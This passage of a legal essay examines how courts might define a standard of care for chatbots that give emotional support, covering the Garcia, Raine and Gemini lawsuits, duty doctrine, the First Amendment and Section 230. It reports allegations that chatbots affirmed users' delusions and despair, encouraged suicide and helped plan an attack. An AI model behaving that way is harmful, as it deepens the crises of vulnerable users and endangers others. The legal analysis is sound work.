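# How courts might define a standard of care for AI systems that give emotional support

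## Negligence law and the lawsuits over chatbots

Negligence is the part of civil law that lets people recover money from someone whose carelessness harmed them. Since 2024, families in the United States have used it, together with related claims about defective products, to sue the makers of AI chatbots after a relative died or suffered a mental breakdown following long conversations with one. Much in these cases depends on how careful the company had to be, which lawyers call the standard of care. Courts have spent more than a century working out this standard for railroads, drivers and doctors, but they have barely begun to do so for software that comforts or counsels people in distress.

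### What a plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four elements. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward that person. The defendant must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care. The breach must have caused the harm. The harm must be of a kind the law compensates, which lawyers call damage. A plaintiff who fails to prove any one of these loses, so even a very careless company owes nothing if its carelessness did not cause the harm.

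Causation requires that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful, and that it was closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless. The second requirement is usually called proximate cause. Both are hard to establish when someone has died by suicide, because the person may have been ill for years before opening the app and the last act was their own. Damage is simple to establish where there is a death or a physical injury, but harder where a surviving plaintiff complains of delusions or despair, because American courts have long been wary of negligence claims for purely psychological harm.

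In American courts, the judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law. The ruling covers a whole class of relationships, and once an appeal court has made it, lower courts must follow it. The jury usually decides breach, causation and the amount of damages. The judge tells the jurors, in very general terms, that the defendant had to use the care that a reasonably careful person or company would have used in the circumstances. The jurors then work out what that required of this defendant. The judge decides breach instead only where reasonable jurors could not disagree about the answer. In England, a judge sitting alone tries almost every negligence claim and gives reasons on both duty and breach.

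Whether someone owes a duty of care and how much care that duty requires are separate questions, though people who write about chatbots often conflate them. Every driver owes a duty to nearby pedestrians, and nobody disputes that any more, but two juries might well disagree about whether 25 miles an hour was too fast past a school on a foggy morning. By contrast, American law generally puts no duty on a passing stranger to rescue a drowning swimmer, so a jury never gets to consider how easy it would have been to throw a rope.

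If a judge rules that an AI company owes a duty of care to its chatbot's users, the company still does not know whether it had to display a hotline number, end the conversation or alert a person. A jury that finds a breach decides only what one company should have done for one user. Jurors give no reasons, and the next jury may decide differently. A standard that other companies could rely on would have to build up over many verdicts, or come from an appeal court or a legislature.

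Most of the families also plead strict product liability, which does not require them to show that anyone was careless. They must show that the product was defective, either in its design or because it lacked a necessary warning. Courts often judge a design by weighing the product's risks against its benefits and against a safer alternative. Much of the evidence would be the same for both claims. But a jury could find ChatGPT defective without deciding what a reasonably careful company would have done, so a family could win its case without changing the standard of care.

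Early in a lawsuit, the defendant can ask the court to dismiss the case. At this pleading stage, the court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they state a valid claim. When reporters write that a company "must face" a lawsuit, they usually mean that the court has refused to dismiss it, without yet weighing any evidence.

### Three kinds of system

People in distress talk to at least three kinds of chatbot. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is built for many tasks, and some people also use it for emotional support. A companion chatbot simulates a friend, partner or character over a continuing relationship. The best-known companion service is Character.AI. Its users chat with a large stock of "Characters" made mostly by other users (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).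 A therapy chatbot is one that its maker builds or markets to treat or relieve mental health problems. The lawsuits described below all concern general-purpose assistants or companion chatbots. Neither kind is sold as treatment, which makes it harder to borrow a standard of care from medicine.

The categories also overlap. In a memorandum published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for several of the families argue that ChatGPT's design makes it more like a companion. They point to its human-like mannerisms, its round-the-clock availability, its memory of intimate details, and its tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. They say users can come to treat such a product as a therapist or a close friend. They also allege that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress or respond to it properly. This complaint concerns crisis safeguards, the measures a system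 uses to detect and respond to signs of suicide, self-harm, delusion or other acute distress.

According to the same memorandum, OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, 67.7 million of them in the United States. That total covers every kind of use, including homework and recipes, so it is only an upper limit on the number who seek emotional support. If one user in a thousand raised a personal crisis in a given week, that would still be 700,000 people. A precaution that costs little per conversation could therefore be expensive in total, and a rare failure could harm many people.

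### The Character.AI cases

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided what standard of care applies to a chatbot that talks with someone in distress. Judges have allowed claims to proceed, ruled on which court should hear them, and grouped them to be handled together. No trial has tested the allegations of harm in these cases.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first of the cases against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that a chatbot modeled on a "Game of Thrones" character had encouraged him to take his own life. The suit, in federal court in the Middle District of Florida, also named Google, which had invested heavily in the company. The ABA Journal's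 *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* lists wrongful death, negligence and unfair business practices among her claims.

In May 2025 the court let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including the wrongful death claim and a claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. It dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. The court's reasoning bears on duty, but the court heard no evidence about how careful Character Technologies had been because the case was at the pleading stage.

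It never heard any, because in January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the terms or ask to reopen it. The case had come closer than any other to a ruling on reasonable care, but a settlement sets no legal precedent. Other families were settling too. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, names *Montoya v. Character Technologies* as another of the cases and lists Google, its parent Alphabet and Character.AI's two founders among the defendants likely to settle.

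On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for reorganizing or selling a company under court supervision, and was looking for a buyer. In its statement, which Dupré quotes, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." A Chapter 11 filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but usually not those against its co-defendants.

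### *Raine* and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The same day, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. In November 2025 it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

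More suits followed that month. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked California's courts to group eight cases, including *Raine*, under the title "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation." Five of the eight were over deaths, according to the motion reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The dead were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over their own injuries, so the old caution about psychological harm could matter to them in a way that it does not to the Raines. Four of the eight cases also relied on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself prove breach.

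OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. By then the group had grown to twelve cases, filed in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. They are now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Tech Justice Law is one of the organizations representing the plaintiffs, and its *Case Update* describes the shared issue as whether GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, is a defective product.

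This kind of coordination assigns the cases to one judge for the stages before trial. It spares witnesses from repeating their testimony and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, which is real here because there is little precedent to follow. The plaintiffs' lawyers described chatbot litigation as having "a paucity of appellate authority." Coordination also delays the cases. Murphy's order paused most activity, including challenges to the pleadings, until a permanent judge took over. A court would first have to decide whether the negligence claims are valid when it rules on those challenges.

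That permanent judge is Ethan Schulman. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases at the time of a July 24, 2026 hearing, and that plaintiffs' lawyers said the number could soon reach 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last years. Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI. In early August, while the litigation was still at an early stage, Schulman approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

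Four more people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group. One case concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on December 1, that conversations with ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

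In a separate San Francisco case in April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked for several weeks at the request of his former girlfriend, who says that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order from an emergency hearing. A judge can grant such an order to prevent short-term harm without deciding whether the company was negligent.

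### The states

State governments have also sued, mostly on a different legal theory. Kentucky was the first to sue a companion service, accusing Character Technologies of unfair and deceptive practices early in 2026 (Frances and Pierre, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed. Each sued in their own state's courts, but they shared lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

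According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. This charge is about honesty, so a company that took reasonable care could still lose if it had promised more than that, and a careless company that had promised nothing might win. The suits could still matter a good deal to the families, because the states also allege that OpenAI rushed out new models with too little safety testing and that insiders had warned about the dangers. Evidence for either allegation would help a plaintiff trying to prove breach.

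### The federal cases

Two wrongful death suits are in federal court in Northern California. The first, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns the same Connecticut deaths as First County Bank's case. Emily Lyons, who administers the estate of the son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, sued on December 29, 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT confirmed and deepened his belief that his family was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or put it on hold because the bank's suit was already pending in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026.

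Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Lyons, lists this on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied." That is accurate, but the motion was about whether two courts should work on overlapping cases at once, and Seeborg did not rule on whether OpenAI had been careful enough. He did write, in a passage relevant to the standard of care and quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that the two cases might come out differently. Failure to warn depends on what the defendant knew or should have known of the risk, he reasoned, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may not be the same as the risk that he would hurt his mother. If later courts take that view, they will ask which danger a company should have foreseen, because asking whether it was careful "about mental health" will be too vague. By November 2026 the case was still active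 and had passed to Judge William Orrick.

The second suit, *Gavalas v. Google*, is about Gemini. Joel Gavalas sued on March 4, 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to O'Brien's (2026) summary, the complaint describes a series of escalating delusions that ended in suicide. One involved a "mission" near Miami International Airport on which Gemini allegedly guided him. Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that this appeared to be the first wrongful death suit over Gemini. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists negligence and defective design as the two main claims, and June 2, 2026 as the date of the first case management conference, where the judge and lawyers plan a schedule. In November 2026, another suit over Gemini, brought by a North Carolina couple, reached federal court in California. According to Law360's *Google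 Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, they allege that Google negligently put a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops and that their 13-year-old daughter developed a life-threatening obsession with it.

OpenAI has also begun to contest the first element of negligence, a duty of care. A woman sued it in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that in September 2026 the company asked the federal court there to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the man was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. If a court accepts that argument, the case ends before any jury considers how careful OpenAI should have been.

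## Whether a company owes a distressed user a duty of care

### The *Garcia* ruling

Character Technologies made a similar no-duty argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) and lost. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether Megan Garcia had adequately alleged that the company owed her son, Sewell, a duty. The company relied on an old Florida rule that a duty to prevent someone's suicide normally comes from taking the person into custody, as a psychiatric hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. Her lawyers argued that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that they had cited no authority for this.

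Conway instead found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which concerned a man whose trenching machine struck a buried power cable. The Florida Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care over it, and a later court added that the defendant must be able to control the risk. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had plenty of notice of the risk, having earlier built a model called LaMDA at Google. According to the complaint, Google employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text, and Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway concluded that releasing Character.AI created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so on the facts alleged they had a duty to reduce that risk or see that someone took sufficient precautions.

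This conclusion takes up one paragraph of a 49-page order, and the same reasoning would cover nearly any company that releases a product knowing it might hurt people. That is less surprising in Florida, where the *McCain* court described duty as a minimal threshold for opening the courthouse doors and juries decide most disputes about precautions.

The ruling is still a weak precedent. It came at the pleading stage, before any evidence of what the defendants knew. Conway was a federal trial judge applying Florida law, so her reading binds neither the Florida courts nor other federal judges, including the one hearing the Florida State University case. No appeal court reviewed it before the settlement. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a critical page by a free-speech group, points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses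 to dismiss a case. Garcia's lawyers called the decision "truly historic" in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), while *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that early wins like this one offer plaintiffs "false hope."

### California's general duty

Most of the pending cases are in California, where the default rule favors plaintiffs. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. A court presumes the duty exists and asks whether there is good reason for an exception.

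In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about. The California Supreme Court listed considerations that might justify an exception to the general duty of care. Some concern foreseeability: whether harm to the plaintiff was foreseeable, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to that injury. The others concern policy and include moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden that a duty would put on defendants and the community, and the availability of insurance.

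Justice Joshua Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, set out how California judges now apply these factors. They consider a whole category of conduct and leave the details of one company's behavior to the jury. They assess foreseeability from what defendants could have known at the time, but assess the policy factors by looking forward. So a judge deciding whether OpenAI owed a duty over a conversation in early 2025 should ask what chatbot companies could foresee then, setting aside what people have since learned from the lawsuits, but should assess the burden of a duty by what precautions would cost from now on.

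Several factors seem to favor the families. Groban noted that courts find moral blame where a defendant knows of a hidden danger and fails to act, profits from a risk it created, or has much greater control over the risk than the plaintiff. Each description could fit a company that kept an emotionally engaging model on the market after its staff warned against it, if the families prove it did so. The certainty factor is harder for the three surviving plaintiffs to meet, because it matters mainly where the only injury is intangible. The parties will dispute the connection between conduct and injury in almost every case, for the same reasons that causation is hard to prove.

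### Creating a risk and failing to rescue

The plaintiff must show that section 1714 applies before any of these factors matter. The general duty covers people who create a risk or make someone's position worse, but not bystanders. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges only a failure to protect must first show a special reason for a duty, such as a special relationship. Courts can then use the *Rowland* factors to limit that duty, but not to create one.

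The argument for a duty of care is stronger when a chatbot makes a user's position worse than when it fails to help. If a user who wants help with a cover letter mentions feeling suicidal and the chatbot carries on with the letter, that looks like a failure to rescue, although a lawyer could reply that the company invited the conversation and designed the chatbot that ignored the remark. A chatbot that agrees for months with a user's growing belief that relatives are spying on him comes much closer to making his position worse. The cases against OpenAI allege this second kind of conduct more often than the first, which is probably the plaintiffs' best answer to the claim that the company had no duty.

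Words can create a risk in this sense. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who found its traveling disc jockey first. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road, and its driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the station because it had created the danger by encouraging the race, even though the teenagers drove recklessly. OpenAI would answer that the station chose the one message it broadcast, while ChatGPT produces a reply to each user that nobody at the company has read. A plaintiff would reply that OpenAI chose how to train ChatGPT.

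If a court sees only a failure to help, the plaintiff needs an exception to the general rule that there is no duty to help others. The main exception is a special relationship, such as between a hotel and its guest or a jailer and a prisoner. In a 2018 case about a student who attacked a classmate in a UCLA laboratory, the California Supreme Court said that in these relationships, one party typically depends on the other for protection, and the other has some control over the means of providing it. The duty is typically owed to a defined community, not to the public at large, and the party that owes it often benefits from the relationship.

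A companion chatbot company's relationship with a teenage subscriber meets part of this description. The teenager may depend on the chatbot emotionally, and the company earns a fee and controls every reply. But the company cannot see who else is at home or remove a danger from the room, and emotional dependence on a chatbot is not obviously the same as relying on it for protection. ChatGPT is a harder case because a service with hundreds of millions of users hardly looks like a defined community, unless a court limits the relationship to users the system has identified as being in crisis.

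The other exception covers voluntary undertakings. A person who undertakes to protect someone must do it with reasonable care, and is liable if carelessness increases the danger or if someone relied on the help. A parent who let a child use a chatbot because its maker promised to send an alert in an emergency would have a good argument if the alert never came. The argument would be weaker if the parent had never heard of the feature. The duty extends only as far as the promise, so the doctrine awkwardly exposes a company that announces an ambitious safeguard to more legal risk than one that promises nothing.

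### Pastors and psychotherapists

The California precedent hardest for the families to overcome is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large Los Angeles church, received counseling from its pastors and died by suicide in 1979. The pastors knew he had attempted suicide before. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to make such referrals.

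The court reasoned that knowing someone is in danger does not create a special relationship. Its earlier cases had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals, which controlled the patient's surroundings. The court also found the connection between the pastors' conduct and the death too weak, partly because doctors had examined Nally and his family knew of the risk. It worried that clergy and volunteers might stop counseling troubled people if they could be sued, and that judges would struggle to define reasonable care for counselors with very different beliefs. Two justices thought the pastors owed a duty but had not breached it.

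Families would rather compare a chatbot with the psychotherapist in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his psychologist at Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later narrowed the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

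*Tarasoff* therefore applies more readily to a user who threatens someone else than to one who is suicidal. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend it to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents of her suicide risk, although it accepted that he might have to take other steps to protect her. Any duty to take such steps comes from the ordinary doctor-patient relationship, which a chatbot company does not have with its users.

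A chatbot is more like the pastor in that it has no license. The policy concern in *Nally* also applies, because a company worried about liability might program its chatbot to refuse all talk of despair, and some users would lose the only listener they were willing to confide in. Other parts of the reasoning apply poorly. The pastors had their memories of private meetings, while a chatbot company has a written record and can have software check every message as it arrives. A company also writes its own rules for the conversation, so a court would not have to choose between religious traditions. Displaying a referral takes the company very little effort. If the service offers a character labeled "Therapist," as Garcia alleged Character.AI did, the company can hardly stress that it employs no therapists.

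*Nally* should matter most where the plaintiff claims only that the chatbot failed to refer someone to help. It should matter less where the plaintiff can prove that the chatbot deepened the crisis, because the main negligence claim against the pastors was that they had not done enough. Neither precedent settles what a company owes a user after its product has made them worse.

### OpenAI's argument in the shooting cases

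Lawsuits against OpenAI by victims of violence are testing the limits of *Tarasoff*. In the Florida State University case, Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed, says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI knew something like it would happen. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In its motion to dismiss, which Law360 summarized, the company denies that it foresaw the attack or had a duty to warn.

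Foresight is harder to deny in the case of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people before dying by suicide. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions against the victims' suits. British Columbia has also sued. Its complaint, as described in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, alleges that OpenAI staff flagged the attacker's ChatGPT messages as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders refused.

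In its motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a school shooting, OpenAI denies that it has the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a specific person, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the harm was foreseeable, since a system that recommended help 500 times had presumably detected that something was wrong. Still, knowledge alone was not enough to create a duty in *Nally*, and a general interest in violence is not a threat against an identifiable person. OpenAI therefore has a respectable argument that it had no duty to call the police. That argument would be weaker if the victims could prove that ChatGPT helped plan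 the attack, because OpenAI's own product would then have helped create the risk.

### What *Gilead* adds

In August 2026 the California Supreme Court gave companies a new argument against a duty of care. The plaintiffs in *Gilead* alleged that the company's HIV drug had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that the drug was not defective but claimed that Gilead had negligently delayed a safer one to protect its profits. The court held that a drug maker owes no duty of care to users of the existing drug in these circumstances.

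Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer can be negligent toward its customers when its product has no defect, because decades of cases have defined a manufacturer's duty as designing, making and marketing products without defects. A looser rule would let plaintiffs avoid the tests for a defect by arguing that the company had behaved unreasonably. But the court left this question open and decided the case on the *Rowland* factors. The alternative drug had been tested in one two-week trial with 30 subjects. Bringing it to market would have required years of further trials, regulatory approval and a projected $100 million. A duty might also have discouraged companies from studying alternatives, for fear that early results would be used in a lawsuit.

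The holding is narrow. *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that the reasoning relies heavily on how little testing the alternative had undergone. The families suing OpenAI also allege that ChatGPT *was* defective, and Groban wrote that the decision does not affect ordinary claims of negligent design and marketing.

It could still hurt them on particular points. If a family argued that OpenAI should have released a better detector of suicidal messages six months sooner, OpenAI would compare the detector to automatic emergency braking. Groban warned that the plaintiffs' theory might expose a car maker to liability for not introducing that feature earlier. The answer probably depends on how far development had progressed. A detector that had passed its tests and was ready to switch on would be further along than a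 drug that had been tried on 30 people.

Technology companies often argue that their software is a service, not a product, to avoid strict product liability. *Gilead* also complicates this defense, because Groban's doubts concern manufacturers of products. A company that persuades the judge that ChatGPT is a service may escape strict liability but still face the general duty in section 1714, without a clear right to insist that the plaintiff prove a defect.

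### What the First Amendment allows

Even if a company clearly owed a duty, the First Amendment could be an obstacle, because it restricts damages awards as well as criminal laws and the harm in these cases comes largely through words. American courts have usually rejected negligence claims against people who published something that a reader or listener then acted on. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court refused to hold a record company liable for the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne. It relied on the First Amendment and also found no duty. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeal court ruled against mushroom hunters who fell ill after trusting an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

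Conway, of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was not prepared to hold at that stage that these cases protect a chatbot's output as speech. She allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but found that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." It had compared its Characters to people on social media and characters in video games without saying what made them alike. Conway drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised about content moderation, which was whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model.

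Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued the opposite in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). In their view, the First Amendment protects chatbot output because users have a right to receive information and companies have a right to speak through software they build, so the program needs no rights of its own. In her order, Conway does not really answer the argument about users, even though she had already let the company invoke their rights. FIRE calls her analysis "cursory," which seems fair. Later courts will probably treat at least some chatbot output as protected speech.

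Protected speech can still lead to liability in some circumstances. *Weirum* upheld damages for words that created a physical danger. Defamation, or liability for damaging falsehoods, has its own constitutional rules, and in July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court allowed a defamation claim over AI output to proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. But courts have no comparable settled rules for reconciling negligence with free speech, and a rule against saying anything unreasonable would be worryingly vague.

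### Design and content

Conway avoided the difficulty by separating the app from its output. She noted that courts generally do not treat ideas as products but may treat the medium that delivers them as one. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and about what Characters said about suicide. She had also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made Characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed within it. She drew this distinction for product liability, but a defendant will want it applied to negligence too.

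Google has moved to dismiss the *Gavalas* case, arguing that the complaint is framed around Gemini's design but is really about its output, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case over Florida* (2026) reports that Google added two arguments in July: a "hazard" in words and ideas cannot support a tort claim, and decisions about when Gemini should refuse to respond are editorial judgments. Joshi is opposing a similar defense by OpenAI in Florida, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court appears to have ruled on either motion by early December 2026.

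Google has a point. Conway treated imitating a stutter or a nervous "uhm" as a design choice, but novelists also write dialogue this way. Almost any complaint about a chatbot's wording can be restated as a complaint about its training, so if the label were all that mattered, plaintiffs' lawyers could present nearly all of them as design claims.

A duty of care may be easier to defend if a company can comply without changing what its chatbot says. A court could require the company to test a model on simulated conversations with distressed users before releasing it, without dictating the model's replies. A classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, can also flag signs of crisis without changing the reply. Age checks leave the replies alone too, but they restrict who may use the chatbot. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify ages in *Free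 Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), though that decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Requiring every chatbot user to prove their age would burden adults seeking lawful conversation and would be harder to defend.

First Amendment problems begin with what a company must do after its classifier flags something. A duty to bring in a trained person or pause a session can be viewpoint-neutral, but Google would argue that a required refusal interferes with its editorial judgment. A duty to show a crisis line number compels speech, although courts allow some requirements to disclose plain facts. A duty to disagree with a user's despair, or to tell a deluded user that he is wrong, intrudes most on the conversation. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), the federal appeals court above Conway's treated even a licensed therapist's talk with a client as speech when it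 blocked local bans on one kind of therapy. A judge concerned about the First Amendment could therefore let a jury consider whether OpenAI tested and monitored properly, but not whether a particular reply was wise.

That compromise would not entirely spare courts from judging the chatbot's answers. A test needs some idea of what counts as a bad answer, and skipping the test harms a user only if a bad answer follows, so jurors would have to read the conversation to decide causation. Even so, courts are more used to asking whether a company investigated a known danger than what its chatbot ought to believe.

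### Section 230

Companies have a separate defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies often rely on it. It fits chatbots poorly because it does not protect a company from liability for content the company helped to create, and a chatbot's maker is at least partly responsible for creating its replies.

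In *Bouck*, an online advertising case described in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court accepted a version of this reasoning. It let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Like *Garcia*, the ruling came at the pleading stage and binds no other court. Character.AI would have a slightly better argument than OpenAI, since its users write descriptions for many Characters. But Garcia alleged that these Characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

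Section 230 does not necessarily protect design decisions. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The claim concerned Snap's own design, which the company could have changed without moderating users' posts.

Neither defense would take its American form in an English court. English law protects free expression as a qualified right, which courts weigh against other rights. It also protects hosts of other people's content, but that protection would be of little use to a company whose own system wrote the words.

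### The social media verdicts

The closest jury test of these ideas was a trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California cases against social media companies, had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 but kept the negligence claims, so the jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless.

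The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They answered separate questions about failure to warn. Kuhl told them not to hold the companies responsible for content other people had posted. On March 25 they found that Meta and YouTube had both been negligent and had both failed to warn. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

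A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. That case concerned unfair and misleading practices, so it offers less guidance on reasonable care. In August, EPIC (2026) reported that a court had ruled against Google, Meta and TikTok in their First Amendment challenge to a California law on addictive feeds for minors. EPIC, a privacy group, had supported the state in the case.

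The Los Angeles verdict shows that jurors can answer an ordinary negligence question about software design. It does not show which features other companies should have removed, because jurors were asked only for a general finding. It also does not establish a duty, because Kuhl decided that question before the trial, and an appeal court may still reconsider it. After *Gilead*, Meta and YouTube will probably also argue that a company cannot be negligent in designing something unless the plaintiff proves a defect.

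Kuhl's instruction would be difficult to copy in a trial over ChatGPT. The jurors in Los Angeles could ignore the posts and videos, because other people had made them, and still consider endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. ChatGPT generates its own side of the conversation, so telling jurors to ignore the content would exclude most of the evidence. If the judge let them consider all of it, the court would have to confront the First Amendment question that Conway put off.

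## Whom the company is compared with

To decide whether a company was careless, jurors need some idea of what a careful one would have done. The obvious comparison for a driver is another driver. But both therapists and volunteers talk with distressed people, each in their own way, so when a chatbot does the same, lawyers can argue about whose conduct the company should have matched.

Suppose that an adult who has been using a chatbot to plan a trip writes, late at night, that they have been thinking about suicide. How the chatbot should respond, and how a court would judge its response, depend heavily on whom the company is compared with. In *Raine*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT advised Adam Raine more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). That number could help or hurt OpenAI, depending on the comparison.

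### A careful software company

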